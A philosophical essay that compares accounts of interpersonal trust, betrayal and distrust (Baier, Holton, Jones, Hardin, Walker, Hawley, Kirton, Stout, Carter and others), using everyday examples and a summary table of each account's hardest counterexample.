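Philosophers who say that trust makes us vulnerable to betrayal may mean that the people we trust can betray us, that we are prone to feel betrayed when they fail us, or that we would be justified in feeling that way. These claims are easy to confuse because all three are true in the standard examples.

Feeling betrayed doesn't always coincide with being betrayed. Suppose your friend, who was meant to wake you, decides to let you sleep and then tells you that her alarm didn't go off. You believe her and feel at most irritated, but she has betrayed you. Or suppose that an ambulance took her away at five, and her brother, who is usually honest, tells you that she left you asleep on purpose. You feel betrayed, and what he told you justifies the feeling, but she hasn't betrayed you.

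People can also feel betrayed when it is doubtful that anyone has wronged them. Kirton takes an example from the psychiatrist Judith Herman's book on trauma. After a navy veteran's ship sank, he and several other enlisted men clung to a raft for about twelve hours. When a rescue ship arrived, it followed the normal procedure and took the officers first, although they were relatively safe in lifeboats. The men on the raft waited another six or seven hours, and some of them drowned. Years later, the veteran was most upset by how his own side had treated him. Kirton thinks that the feeling of betrayal was genuine, but that the rescuers can't be blamed for betraying him, since they were following a procedure that he understood. One could reply that the navy had already betrayed its enlisted men by having such a procedure, but the strength of the veteran's feeling doesn't settle whether it had.

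O'Neil (2017), in *Betraying Trust*, argues that when philosophers say trust can be betrayed, they have usually meant that it disposes us to feel betrayed, and so they have tried to describe the psychology of trust. He thinks this leaves out the more straightforward meaning, which is that trust makes it possible for others to betray us. He compares trust to friendship. Being someone's friend makes you ready to feel betrayed by them, but it also makes it possible for them to betray you. A description of how friends feel about each other doesn't explain that possibility. We also need to know what friends owe each other and why, and O'Neil says the same is true of trust.

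Kirton wants to explain the feeling of betrayal, because people sometimes trust others who have done nothing to encourage that trust, and they can also feel betrayed, even if they have no one to blame. O'Neil is asking about a wrong and Kirton about an emotion, so they don't really contradict each other, but their questions can have different answers in the same case. Suppose a woman silently counts on a colleague to speak up for her at a meeting, and he has no idea of this and says nothing. On Baier's view she may well have trusted him, since people can be unaware that others trust them, and she may feel betrayed. O'Neil holds that you can't betray trust you don't know about, so on his view her colleague hasn't betrayed her.

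The four-step argument is about what failures warrant, so it depends on the claim about justification. Holton's theory supports only the claim about feeling. If trust is partly a readiness to feel betrayed, we would expect trusters to feel betrayed when others fail them, but the feeling might be unjustified every time.

### Failing by accident

Karen Jones made this objection in 2004. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she pointed out that people can fail by accident to do what we trust them to do, and that it would then be inappropriate to feel betrayed. Philip Nickel objected in 2007 that Holton hadn't made clear what would justify feeling betrayed.

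In the Tanner Lectures, Baier describes a fall much like the one in Holton's drama class. Some psychotherapists have their patients fall backwards into one another's arms. Baier imagines that the patient behind her says "Trust me!", as he has been told to, but she is too heavy for him and lands on the floor. She says she would naturally be angry with him and with the psychotherapist who arranged it. The anger seems fair if he should have known that he wasn't strong enough, but she has nothing to forgive if he was strong enough and slipped on a wet patch that nobody had noticed.

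She also retells John Updike's story "Trust Me", in which a father persuades his three-year-old son to jump into the deep end of a swimming pool and then fails to catch him. The boy goes under before his father fishes him out, and his mother slaps his father. As he grows up, the boy continues to trust his father but distrusts his mother. This puzzles Updike's narrator, but Baier finds it reasonable. The father had misjudged what the two of them could manage, but he had acted out of affection. The mother could be counted on to attack anyone who endangered her child, like a mother cat or "a well-programmed robot", and Baier thinks such dependability isn't what we look for in someone we trust. Whether or not Baier is being fair to the mother, the boy neither felt betrayed by his father nor stopped trusting him.

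Holton has a good reply to the objection from accidents, because the participant stance, which comes from Strawson, allows for excuses such as "He was pushed". You can be ready to feel betrayed by your classmates and also ready to drop the feeling if you learn that one of them slipped. *Demoralising Trust* includes this qualification in its statement of such theories, which hold that trusting someone warrants feeling betrayed if they inexcusably fail to do what you trusted them to do.

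This explains the wet patch but leaves open which failures need an excuse. *Demoralising Trust* gives the example of a housemate who has cleaned the bathroom regularly for years. You trust them to clean it this weekend and see no need to say so, but a family emergency calls them away. We would naturally say that the emergency is an excellent excuse. But they need an excuse only if it would have been wrong not to clean the bathroom for no particular reason, and in that case you would have put them under an obligation just by trusting them. *Demoralising Trust* objects that this would make trust a kind of coercive power over other people.

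Kant's neighbours raise the same difficulty. Suppose one of them, unlike the rest, takes the participant stance towards Kant and is ready to feel betrayed if he sleeps in. On Holton's account, this neighbour trusts Kant to take his walk, and that may be right. But if Kant slept in out of laziness, the neighbour's sense of betrayal would be unwarranted, because Kant had no duty to him to be punctual. Someone who takes the participant stance treats Kant as responsible for his actions, but that doesn't determine what Kant is obliged to do.

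Nickel (2007), in *Trust and Obligation-Ascription*, places the missing element in the attitude of trust itself. He argues that trusting someone to do something implies ascribing to them an obligation to do it, which he explains in terms of requiring it of them and of the appropriateness of blame if they don't. He claims that this is better than an account based on reactive attitudes such as resentment, and in one respect it clearly is, because it explains why trusters think their feelings are justified, which a mere readiness to have those feelings does not. But people can ascribe obligations that don't exist, as the one indignant neighbour did when he believed that Kant was obliged to get up on time.

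## What makes a failure a betrayal

Kant's indignant neighbour would have had a fair complaint if Kant had agreed to keep time for the street. But a failure may be a betrayal even without an agreement. Some philosophers think this depends on the motive that people were relying on, and others think it depends on whether Kant knew they were relying on him. These proposals lead to the same verdict on the friend who stood at your door and let you sleep, but to different verdicts on people who behave well for bad reasons and people who don't know that anyone depends on them.

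### Self-interest

Baier held that relying on someone's selfishness isn't trusting them, but Russell Hardin thought that one kind of self-interest was enough for trust. In his theory of "encapsulated interest" (2002), a trustworthy person wants her relationship with you to continue, so she counts your interests among her own. When you trust her, you expect this of her. Kelsall classes this as a theory on which trust is a judgment and not a form of reliance, since you can judge that she would take your interests into account without ever relying on her.

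Suppose you have taken your car to the same garage for years. The owner could charge you for a clutch you don't need, and you would never find out. But he wants you to keep coming back, so he treats your interest in an honest bill as partly his own. You don't have to know whether he is kind. Hardin's theory works best for relationships like this one, where people can't tell much about each other's motives beyond their interests. The theory also distinguishes the garage owner from Kant, who didn't take his walks to stay on good terms with his neighbours.

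Betrayal would then presumably mean dropping someone's interests when they had reason to think you shared them. Suppose the owner is about to retire, and in his last week he sells you the unnecessary clutch. You would probably feel betrayed. Hardin can explain why the owner did it, because a man who is leaving has no reason to keep you as a customer. But the same explanation suggests that you just misjudged his incentives, which warrants only disappointment.

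The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a harder case. An employer treats certain women in his office reasonably well because he daydreams about having sex with them and wants them to stay. The daydreams go against the women's interests, but the women don't know about them, so he can continue without losing any of them. On Hardin's theory he is trustworthy, because he wants the relationship to last and has made enough of their interests his own to keep it going. The women would disagree if they knew why he employed them.

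Hardin, who thought of trust as a three-place relation, might answer that the women can trust their employer to pay them and approve their holidays, and shouldn't trust him with anything else. This is reasonable but incomplete. If they found out about the daydreams, they would feel betrayed even though he had done everything they relied on him to do, because they would object to his reason for doing it.

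### Goodwill

The women had assumed that their employer meant well by them, and Baier thought that trusting people means relying on their goodwill. In 1996 Karen Jones agreed that goodwill was the right motive, but she thought trust required more than expecting it. Some people are kind to everyone, and we can expect to benefit from their kindness without trusting them. People also sometimes object to being trusted. If a man you barely know starts treating you as his closest confidant, you probably mind that he is counting on you, not that he thinks you are kind.

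Jones therefore defined trust as optimism about another person's goodwill and competence in some domain, together with the expectation that she will be "directly and favorably moved by the thought that we are counting on her". The trusted person may sometimes give other considerations more weight than this thought, but you wouldn't trust her if you believed she would reliably do so.

The second part of the definition helps explain the case of the friend at the door. She let you sleep because she would rather you didn't go, which may well have been affection, so it is awkward to say she had no goodwill towards you. But she knew you were counting on her, and on Jones's early account she betrayed you by not giving this enough weight.

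Jones chose the word "optimism" because trust affects how we interpret people. Othello trusts Iago, so he misses signs of a plot that would be obvious to anyone else. Cogley, in *Trust and the Trickster Problem*, objects that this makes trust too much like hope. He describes a wife whose husband has had an affair and still travels for work. She decides not to check up on him, perhaps because she wants to put on a brave face for the children, or because she thinks taking a chance is the only way to save the marriage. She hopes he will be faithful but doesn't believe it, so she doesn't trust him. Cogley replaces optimism with belief. He thinks Othello's blindness might be a halo effect, the tendency to see further good qualities in someone we already think well of.

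Jones could say that optimism is stronger than hope and that the wife doesn't have it. But neither optimism nor belief solves the problem of the confidence trickster. Cogley's example is Bernie Madoff, who paid earlier investors with new investors' money. Suppose he tells a woman that he has nearly enough capital for a wonderful investment, and that the deal will fall through without her. She is kind, and he correctly believes that she will be moved by the thought that he is counting on her. He meets Jones's conditions for trusting her, but it would be ridiculous for him to feel betrayed if she kept her money.

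Cogley thinks feeling betrayed differs from feeling merely disappointed in what the emotion is about. Both can involve anger, sadness or disgust, but people who feel betrayed are upset that someone has ruptured an important relationship. Friends, lovers, and parents and children owe each other goodwill, which is why you can respond to a slight by saying "Aren't we friends?"

On his account, trusting someone therefore requires two beliefs. You believe that you can count on her goodwill and competence, because she will be moved by your counting on her. You also believe that your relationship entitles you to her goodwill. Madoff has the first belief but not the second, because he knows he is only pretending to be the woman's friend. You can trust someone even if the second belief is false. A man who cheats on his partner may still trust her to be faithful, and feel betrayed if she isn't, though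 he has no right to expect it.

This solution makes trust too rare outside close relationships. Most people would say they trust their dry-cleaner with their clothes. Cogley replies that a customer who finds a tear in her new shirt will be angry and disappointed, but she won't feel betrayed unless she and the dry-cleaner have got to know each other and she has come to see him as more than a tradesman. That is plausible for a torn shirt, since he may have torn it by accident. But suppose he lent her best dress to his niece for a wedding and hoped she wouldn't notice. She could reasonably say that he had betrayed her trust, even if they had only ever talked about laundry.

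### What people ought to do

Cogley took the dry-cleaner example from the philosopher Margaret Urban Walker, who does count the customer's attitude as trust. Walker argued in 2006 that when we trust people, we expect them to act as they should and hold them responsible if they don't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several motives she accepts for acting this way, including goodwill, pride in one's role, a sense of obligation, and fear of the penalties for doing a job badly. On her account, people betray our trust when they don't meet a normative expectation. Walker can explain the complaint about the dress by the norm alone that dry-cleaners ought not to lend out their customers' clothes.

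But we also hold people to many things without feeling betrayed when they fail. Cogley describes a crossroads where the driver who arrives first is supposed to go first. If someone who arrived after you pushes in, you may be furious, since she ought to have waited, but it would be strange to feel betrayed. He uses the example against Pamela Hieronymi, who explains trust by how we think about other people's reasons, but it seems at least as much of a problem for Walker's account. Walker could say that the driver merely let you down, though even that suggests a closer connection than two strangers at a junction have.

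Baier's poisoned shop is also a problem for Walker. The customers who still buy their food there believe that nobody ought to poison it, and with good guards they are confident that nobody will. Yet they say they trust their fellow shoppers less than before, which is hard to explain if people can be trustworthy out of fear of penalties.

Katherine Hawley raised a more general objection in 2014. She asked what facts make trust or distrust appropriate, and thus when we are entitled to the expectations that go with it. Walker can say that Kant's neighbour had no right to expect what he did of Kant, but she still needs to explain why he lacked that right when the customer has a right to expect her dress to stay on its hanger.

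### Being counted on

A possible answer is that you may hold someone to something when she knows you are counting on her to do it. Jones adopted a view of this kind in 2012, after she had stopped explaining trust in terms of goodwill, and Victoria McGeer and Philip Pettit defended another in 2017. If it is clear to someone that you are relying on her to do something, that gives her a reason to do it, other things being equal. She is trustworthy if she finds the reason compelling, and in trusting her you expect that she will.

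This view keeps the second part of Jones's earlier definition and drops the first. Your friend's motive for waking you may be love, duty or conscientiousness, as long as she treats your counting on her as a reason to do it. Jones is still stricter than Walker about motives. She rules out indifference and ill will, because people who don't care about you, or who hate you, are unlikely to see your dependence on them as a reason to act.

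If Jones is right, betrayal is a failure to give someone's dependence the weight it deserves. Avishai Margalit, whom Kelsall quotes, makes a similar point when he writes that the real insult in betrayal is discovering that you weren't on the betrayer's mind at all. That is too strong for the friend at the door, who was thinking about you but treated your dependence on her as something she could set aside because she wanted your company.

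People can also fail us while taking our dependence seriously. Jones points out that two people may count on you for incompatible things, and she thinks you must then be untrustworthy to one of them. Suppose your sister needs you at the hospital at the same hour that a friend expects you to meet him at the airport. You go to the hospital, ring your friend to apologise and arrange a taxi for him. It seems odd to call you untrustworthy when you gave his dependence about as much weight as you could. Jones's own emphasis on responsiveness suggests it is better to say that you didn't do what he trusted you to do, but you didn't betray him either.

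People can't respond to trust they don't know about, so McGeer and Pettit require the truster to make clear that she is assuming the other person will prove reliable. It would follow that you don't trust the strangers in Baier's library stacks, since they don't know you are counting on them.

An example from Hawley sharpens the same difficulty. Your daughter is at a party, and her friend promises her, not you, to stay until the end and drive her home. You know about the promise, so you drink several glasses of wine and can no longer fetch her yourself. Hawley says you trust the friend to keep her promise, though the friend may not know you are relying on it.

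McGeer and Pettit could say that your daughter trusts the friend, while you only rely on the friend to be trustworthy towards her. This seems partly right, because if the friend leaves early, she has betrayed your daughter, and you would be angry mostly on your daughter's behalf. In the library case, they would have to say that strangers know in a general way that everyone around them is counting on them not to attack. That may be true, but it is very different from someone making it clear to you that she is relying on you.

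### Commitment

On Hawley's own, simpler account, to trust someone to do something is to believe that she has a commitment to do it, and to rely on her to meet that commitment. That person doesn't need to know that you trust her, and her commitment doesn't have to be to you. Commitments, as Hawley understands them, may be explicit or implicit, weighty or trivial, and even unwelcome, and some come with a person's role. In Kelsall's example of an implicit commitment, someone asks you, "Are there any beers in the fridge?" If you answer, you commit to answering truthfully, although you never said that you would.

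This explains why the man whose partner usually makes dinner can't complain when she doesn't. She never committed to cooking. If she says at breakfast that she will cook tonight and then goes out with friends, he does have a complaint, even if he is no hungrier than on other evenings and was no more confident that she would cook. In a similar example from Hawley, a colleague misjudges quantities and always brings too much lunch to work. You may plan to eat what she leaves, but if one day she finishes it herself, she owes you no apology.

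Hawley's account also covers the trickster. A promise obtained by fraud doesn't create a genuine commitment, and the trickster knows this, so he lacks one of the beliefs that trust requires. Kant's indignant neighbour, by contrast, believed in a commitment that Kant had never made.

On this account, the trusted party wrongs you by not meeting a commitment. That seems to describe being let down better than it describes betrayal in the strict sense. The friend who set her alarm for the evening and the friend who stood outside your door both failed to meet the same commitment, but only the second betrayed you. Hawley would have to add something to explain the difference, such as that the second friend knew what she was doing.

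Hawley's indifference to motives is more of a problem. She calls people trustworthy if they do what they are committed to doing, "regardless of motive". On her account, you can also trust someone without believing that their commitment will motivate them. So in the drama class, you trust your classmates both times you fall, even when you are counting only on their fear of failing the course. Hawley could accept this, since your classmates did take on the task. But if both falls involve trust, then trust can't explain why you were ready to feel betrayed in only one of them.

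### The navy rescuers

Kirton argues that people can trust others to do things they have no commitment to do, or even to act against their commitments. His main example is the navy veteran who felt betrayed when his rescuers followed procedure and took the officers first. In a more ordinary example, two people agree that their sexual relationship has no strings attached and that neither has to be faithful, but one feels betrayed when the other sees someone else.

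Hawley's defenders might say that these people feel betrayed but that nobody has betrayed them. Kirton agrees that the rescuers didn't betray the veteran, but objects that Hawley has then explained only when the trusted party is at fault, not why trusting makes us prone to feeling betrayed. Kirton's argument also assumes that the veteran trusted the rescuers to ignore their procedure. He infers this from the veteran's feeling of betrayal, because he holds that only trust can be betrayed. Someone who doubts this could say that the veteran desperately needed the rescuers to break the rule, and perhaps hoped they would, without trusting them to do it.

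Another defence is that there were implicit commitments, of the navy to all its men and of the lovers to each other. Kirton calls this ad hoc, because we would be inferring the commitment from the fact that someone felt betrayed. He also points out that an explicit agreement is meant to rule out implicit commitments. This is convincing for the lovers, whose agreement covered exactly what hurt them, but less so for the navy, because a rule about whom to rescue first doesn't cancel a general commitment to rescue everyone.

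As Kirton describes them, neither the veteran nor the lover was mistaken about what others had committed themselves to.

Kirton explains both cases by attachment, the term developmental psychologists such as John Bowlby and Mary Ainsworth used for the emotional bond between children and their caregivers. He thinks adults have a similar need to feel secure with particular people and within a group, and that we feel betrayed when others show us that we don't matter to them. The veteran could accept that officers came first and still need to matter to his own side. The lover, too, had become attached despite the agreement.

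For Kirton, this need for other people also helps to explain why commitments bind us. In Kirton's example, a colleague who promises to bring you a CD of his music, wrongly thinking that you want to hear it, doesn't really owe you the CD. That may be right, but you can have no interest in the CD and still need other people. A villager can also owe a hermit the firewood he promised him, even if the hermit has stopped caring what anyone thinks of him.

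Kirton's explanation is also less natural for people we barely know. You can trust a plumber to fix the boiler without being attached to him. Kirton answers that we are attached to a wider social group, and that the plumber can make us feel that we don't matter much in it. No doubt this sometimes happens, but if a plumber takes your deposit and disappears, you can feel that he has betrayed your trust without wondering about your place in society.

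### Distrust

Hawley thought that philosophers had neglected distrust, and that a good theory of trust should explain it too. Distrust is different from a lack of trust or a decision not to rely on someone. If you don't ask a colleague for help because you know she is busy, you aren't distrusting her. You should probably apologise if you discover that you distrusted someone unfairly, but not if you only failed to notice how sociable she is.

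Hawley pointed out that she doesn't rely on her colleagues to buy her champagne next Friday, but that it would be offensive to say she distrusts them to do it. If they did buy her a bottle, she would have no reason to feel guilty for not having relied on it. A theory should therefore explain trust and distrust together, and why neither attitude fits cases like this.

Goodwill theories don't explain distrust well. If trust is reliance on someone's goodwill, distrust should be a refusal to rely on someone because we expect ill will, but you can distrust someone simply because they are careless. D'Cruz's *Trust and Distrust* discusses Meena Krishnamurthy's account of why Martin Luther King distrusted white moderates. In her account, King thought that they had the right reasons to act justly, but that fear and inertia would stop them.

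On Hawley's account, you distrust someone to do something when you believe she has a commitment to do it but don't rely on her to meet it. Hawley's colleagues have no commitment to buy champagne, so she neither trusts nor distrusts them to buy it. She treats meeting an armed stranger in the Wild West the same way. There is an uneasy truce in town, but you meet him in the desert, where everyone knows there are no rules. You can try to predict whether he will shoot you, but you can't appropriately trust or distrust him not to, because nobody there has made a commitment not to shoot. Hawley says that if he does shoot, he shows many vices, but untrustworthiness isn't one of them. However, she also allows that commitments can be implicit and unwelcome, and it isn't obvious why a commitment not to shoot strangers couldn't be one of these.

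Tallant (2017), in *Commitment in Cases of Trust and Distrust*, objects that people can decline to rely on a commitment for reasons unrelated to distrust. Ethel needs someone to water her plants while she is on holiday. Alice promises to do it, and then Alistair offers as well. Ethel chooses Alistair because he has been having a difficult time and she thinks getting out of the house would do him good. She recognises Alice's promise and doesn't rely on it, but she doesn't distrust Alice. You might reply that Alice no longer has a commitment once Ethel turns her down. Tallant proposes a small repair in any case: distrust requires not relying on someone because you have reservations about whether you can.

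D'Cruz's counterexample is harder to answer. A financier buys insurance that will pay him if certain borrowers default on their loans. He believes the borrowers have a commitment to repay, but he doesn't rely on them to meet it, because he thinks they won't. On Hawley's definition, he therefore distrusts them. But he would profit from a default, and it sounds wrong to say that he distrusts the borrowers when he hopes they will let their lenders down. Tallant's repair doesn't help, since the financier has every reservation about the borrowers that it requires.

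Hawley could insist that the financier does distrust the borrowers and has found a way to profit from it. The ordinary use of "distrust" may be too loose to rule that out. Or she could count only commitments made to the person who trusts or distrusts. The borrowers owe repayment to the lenders, so the financier would neither trust nor distrust them. But then you couldn't trust your daughter's friend to drive her home, because the friend made that promise to your daughter and not to you.

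D'Cruz suggests that the missing element may be a threat, since distrust seems to be a defensive stance. Unlike the financier, a lender might buy the same insurance on his own loans because he fears losing his money. Both make the same prediction about the same borrowers, but only the lender is protecting himself from them, and only he seems to distrust them.

If distrust is defensive, it needn't stop us from relying on someone. Sometimes we have no choice but to rely on people we distrust. *Matters of Interpersonal Trust* (Kirton, 2018) therefore treats distrust as wariness, and as the opposite of feeling assured about someone, not of relying on them.

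Refusing to rely on a committed person doesn't always show distrust either. D'Cruz imagines that you face a difficult court case and your nephew, a newly qualified lawyer, begs to represent you. You don't doubt his commitment, but you turn him down because he has too little experience. You may only be judging that he isn't ready, but if you also think he ought to know that, you are starting to distrust him. This kind of distrust tends to spread, because a person who doesn't know the limits of his competence in one matter may not know them in others.

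Some philosophers have concluded from disagreements like these that there are several kinds of trust, but most still look for a single account. The main proposals differ as follows.

| Account | What the trusted party must have | Must it know that it is trusted? | Hardest counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardin | A motive: wanting the relationship to last, and so sharing the truster's interests | Not necessarily, but it must value the relationship | The employer who treats women well so that he can daydream about them |
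| Jones (1996) | A motive: goodwill, along with being moved by the truster's counting on it | Yes | The trickster who counts on his victim's kindness |
| Cogley | A motive: goodwill that it owes to the truster because of their relationship | Yes | The dry-cleaner who is not a friend |
| Walker | No particular motive, but it must do what it ought to do | No | The driver who pushes in at the crossroads |
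| Jones (2012); McGeer and Pettit | Responsiveness to the truster's dependence as a reason to act | Yes | Strangers who don't know that anyone is trusting them |
| Hawley | A commitment, which it meets for whatever motive | No | The lovers with no strings attached; for distrust, the financier |
| Kirton | Nothing in particular; the truster must need to matter to it or to its group | No | The plumber to whom nobody is attached |

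## Trust without betrayal, and betrayal without trust

Most of the accounts in the table try to explain why people who trust are open to betrayal. Some philosophers think this starting point is wrong, because we often trust people whose failures wouldn't betray us. If so, being open to betrayal isn't necessary for trust. It may not be sufficient either, if people can betray someone who doesn't trust them.

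### Let down but not betrayed

In *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty*, Stout lists failures that he thinks breach trust without betraying anyone. A goalkeeper leaves the near post to a defender, who misses the ball. A stranger tells you the wrong time. You greet someone in the street and he ignores you. An author agrees to send an editor a paper by a certain date and doesn't. The editor has a complaint, and may be annoyed or resentful, but Stout thinks it would be quite inappropriate for her to feel betrayed.

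These cases are too ordinary to dismiss, and they show that a failure of trust needn't be a betrayal, but not yet that some trust can't be betrayed. The defender who misses the ball has only let the goalkeeper down, but if he had stepped aside because a gambling syndicate was paying him, he would have betrayed the whole team. So the goalkeeper's trust could have been betrayed, even though it wasn't this time. The greeting is harder to treat this way, because even if the man ignored you on purpose to humiliate you, he didn't betray you if you hardly know each other.

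Stout explains trust as reliance within a collaboration. The goalkeeper and the defender are protecting the same goal, and the goalkeeper does his part assuming that the defender will do his. Stout therefore adds a fourth place to the relation, so that A, in doing one thing, trusts B to do another as part of the same joint enterprise. Kant's neighbours had no joint enterprise with him, so they only relied on him. Soldiers who come out under a white flag do have one with the enemy, since one side has to surrender and the other has to accept. Even telling someone the time is a small collaboration, in which one person says what he knows and the other believes him.

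Stout leaves open what distinguishes working together from working separately towards the same end, and his account depends heavily on the answer. If you and the strangers in Baier's library are collaborating to keep the peace, it is hard to think of two people in the same room who aren't collaborating. If you and the strangers aren't collaborating, then on Stout's account you don't trust them.

On Stout's view, only collaborations that require loyalty can end in betrayal. If the author does write the paper but sends it to a rival journal, the editor may well feel betrayed. A getaway driver who fails to bring the fast car her gang needs for a bank robbery has let them down, but if she tells the police about the plan, she has betrayed them. A passer-by who promises the gang to keep quiet and then goes to the police has breached their trust, but Stout thinks he hasn't betrayed them, because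 he was never one of them. Stout follows George Fletcher in holding that loyalty always involves a third party whom the loyal person rejects, such as another lover or an enemy nation, and in this sense a football club needs loyalty but a trainspotting club doesn't.

This fits the secret that Joanne told Arabella, since keeping a secret means keeping other people out. It doesn't fit the friend who stood outside your door at six. She had no rival of yours to side with, so by Stout's definition she seems only to have let you down. He says that a friend who won't get out of bed at two in the morning to collect you hasn't betrayed you. That sounds right, but your friend was up, remembered her promise, and used your dependence on her to keep you at home. Stout could reply that she took her own side against yours, but then an author who goes on holiday instead of writing would also have betrayed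 his editor, which Stout doesn't want to say. Disloyalty is probably a common way of betraying people, but it doesn't seem to be the only one.

### A friendship that fades

The editor and the goalkeeper have someone to complain about, but *Demoralising Trust* describes a case in which trust fails even though nobody has done anything wrong. Andrea and Ben have been close friends since childhood. Andrea goes abroad for a year, and when she comes back, Ben no longer finds her jokes funny or cares about the hobbies they shared. He has tried to keep the friendship going, and he explains his change of heart to her honestly and kindly. Over the following months he turns down more and more of her invitations, until they stop speaking.

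Andrea trusted Ben to stay her friend, but he didn't. While the friendship lasted, he may have owed her his time and care, but he didn't owe her the friendship itself, and keeping it up out of duty would have been patronising. So Andrea may be as hurt as if he had betrayed her, even though she has nothing to accuse him of.

Andrea's trust in Ben seems to have covered more than her secrets. Trust between friends usually has no time limit, and before she went abroad she was probably planning her life on the assumption that he would remain her friend. She had no doubts about this, so it would be odd to say that she only hoped for it. Hope may be the right word by the end, when she is still inviting him and he keeps refusing.

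If *Demoralising Trust* is right about Andrea, even Baier's cautious phrase "betrayed, or at least let down" doesn't cover every failure of trust, because someone who lets you down gives you grounds for complaint. Baier could reply, as with the goalkeeper, that Ben didn't betray Andrea's trust but could have, for instance by dropping her without a word or mocking her in front of his new friends.

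### Lending a teenager the car

Philosophers call trust "therapeutic" when the truster aims to make the other person more trustworthy. In Victoria McGeer's example, parents lend their teenager the car, believing he may well misuse it but hoping he will become more responsible if they treat him as though he already were. If they expect him to misuse it, it is hard to see how he could betray them by doing so. So it seems that either some trust cannot be betrayed, or the parents don't really trust him.

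Pamela Hieronymi takes the second option. She holds that you fully trust someone to do something only if you believe they will do it, so the parents are acting as if they trusted their son. In *Therapeutic trust*, Carter (2022) sets out Hieronymi's two arguments and rejects both.

Her first argument compares two people to whom you tell a secret. You are sure that one is trustworthy. You have doubts about the other, but you tell her anyway, perhaps to build trust. Both give the secret away, in the same circumstances and for the same reasons. Hieronymi thinks you were more vulnerable to betrayal by the first, because there was more trust to betray. Carter asks us to suppose that your complete confidence in the first person was irrational. You might then feel worse about what she did, but she wouldn't have betrayed you more seriously just because you had been foolish about her. This seems right,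 and it is another case where feeling betrayed differs from being betrayed.

Hieronymi also points out that a teenager who discovers why his parents lent him the car could fairly complain, "But you don't really trust me." Carter answers that the teenager could just as well thank them for trusting him despite their doubts. I expect many teenagers would be grateful, but probably for the chance to prove themselves, and they can appreciate that while still thinking their parents don't trust them. Hieronymi's second argument therefore seems to hold up better than her first.

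Karen Frost-Arnold tries to bring both kinds of trust under one definition. She says you trust someone to do something if you assume in your planning that they will do it, whether or not you believe it. Carter's counterexample is a parent who lends a teenager the car and then buys extra insurance. The parent isn't planning on the car coming back undamaged, but still trusts the teenager therapeutically. Carter adds that the insurance limits the damage, but the parent can still be betrayed.

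Karen Jones suggested in 2004 that in therapeutic trust we think the other person ought to do what we trust them to do, rather than being optimistic that they will. Carter objects that we often think this in ordinary cases too. If someone is drowning and you trust a strong friend to throw them a life vest, you think he ought to throw it. You can also be optimistic about a teenager without believing he will succeed, by dwelling on the times he did better than anyone expected.

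Carter's own account distinguishes ordinary trust from therapeutic trust by their aims. Ordinary trust succeeds if the other person takes care of whatever you entrusted to them. It often strengthens trust as well, but only as a by-product. Therapeutic trust aims to build trust through the other person's success. If you leave your house with a teenager for a weekend for this purpose, you can fail in several ways. He might throw a party, or he might look after the house perfectly and be no closer to you afterwards. You would also fail if he came to trust you more for a reason unrelated to looking after the house, such as reading false stories that weekend about sacrifices you once made for him.

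On this account, therapeutic trust takes skill. The task must be hard enough to matter, but not so hard that the teenager is bound to fail. Looking after a small cactus, for example, would be too easy. The teenager must also be open to trusting you. Carter imagines a girl who has closed herself off from everyone after a traumatic event. She may babysit for you without mishap, but that won't build trust between you. The account also explains why lending a teenager the car can be wise for parents who want to build trust, even when it would be foolish if they only wanted the car back undamaged.

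Carter and Stout don't think therapeutic trust rules out betrayal, and I think they are right, because someone you expect to fail in one way can still betray you in another. If the son brings the car back late with a scratch on the door, his parents would be unreasonable to feel betrayed, since they expected something like this. But if he rents the car out to his friends all weekend and swears that it never left the drive, they could reasonably feel betrayed, because they had allowed for carelessness, and perhaps for some showing off, but not for this.

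### Judas and the cold marriage

In 2014, Katherine Hawley used the story of Judas to suggest that people can betray someone who doesn't trust them. In the story, Jesus knew that Judas would betray him, so it seems that Jesus didn't trust him.

In a more everyday example, a couple have been married for decades and no longer love or trust each other. They stay together out of inertia and a fear of starting again. For years, the wife hasn't expected her husband to be faithful. When she discovers that he has a girlfriend, she feels betrayed, and she seems to be right that he has betrayed her.

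Stout, who thinks that every betrayal is a breach of trust, answers the Judas example by distinguishing the attitude of trust from trusting behaviour. The attitude is a disposition to act trustingly in a range of situations, and you can act that way once without having the disposition. A climber who doesn't trust his partner may grab her hand because there is nothing else to hold, and he is then trusting her not to let go. Similarly, Jesus was trusting Judas to be loyal when he made him an apostle and kept him close, whatever he thought of him. Stout could say the same about the wife, because she keeps up her side of the marriage.

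The climber is a good example, but he doesn't know that his partner will let go. On Stout's own definition, to rely on someone is to work on the assumption that they will do their part. It is hard to see how Jesus could have worked on an assumption he knew to be false. Stout replies that you might do your share of a project you know the other person will ruin, so that the failure will be their responsibility and not yours. People do this, but they seem to be making a point about who is to blame, and I doubt many would say they were trusting anyone.

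A different defence is that these betrayals depend on earlier trust. The wife presumably trusted her husband when they married, and his affair breaks that trust. But suppose she never trusted him. Their families arranged the marriage, she had heard about his habits, and she took his vows to be a formality. Even so, he made those vows to her, and she kept hers. I think he can still betray her by having an affair, though people who think of betrayal as the breaking of trust may disagree.

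The wife's case also makes it harder to use the teenager's against the betrayal test. If an expected failure couldn't be a betrayal, neither Judas nor the husband would have betrayed anyone. A critic who uses all these examples needs another reason why the teenager's parents can't complain. The best one is that they chose to give him room to make mistakes, and so in effect excused some of them in advance. The wife hasn't excused her husband just by giving up on him.

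### Feelings about the relationship

If the wife's case is a genuine betrayal, her husband can betray her because they are married, whether or not she trusts him. Some critics of Holton conclude more generally that a readiness to feel betrayed is not part of trust, even though people who trust usually have it.

One of their objections is that it is odd to define trust by what happens when it fails. A theory of bridges that only described how they collapse would leave out what they are for. But for some things, the possibility of failure belongs in the definition. You couldn't explain a promise to someone who didn't know that people can break one. Holton also mentioned gratitude, which is a response to trust that goes well.

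The critics also point out that if trust is reliance plus a readiness to feel betrayed, it seems to give the truster nothing except another way to get hurt. Holton's climber might gain a closer friendship by taking her companion's hand instead of the rope, but the companion, unlike the rope, can be distracted, and few people would risk their lives for a slightly closer friendship. This is a little unfair to Holton, whose climber thinks the two are equally safe. A readiness to suffer can also come with something valuable. People who love someone are liable to grieve for them, and nobody thinks an account of love should leave this out because it makes love seem less worthwhile.

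The critics' own proposal is more persuasive than these objections. They hold that trust is just a belief that the other person will follow the norms of your relationship. This view develops Israel's account of trust as reliance on such rules. When a belief turns out to be false, the appropriate response is to revise it. A scientist may be disappointed when the data refute her hypothesis, but the disappointment was not part of believing it.

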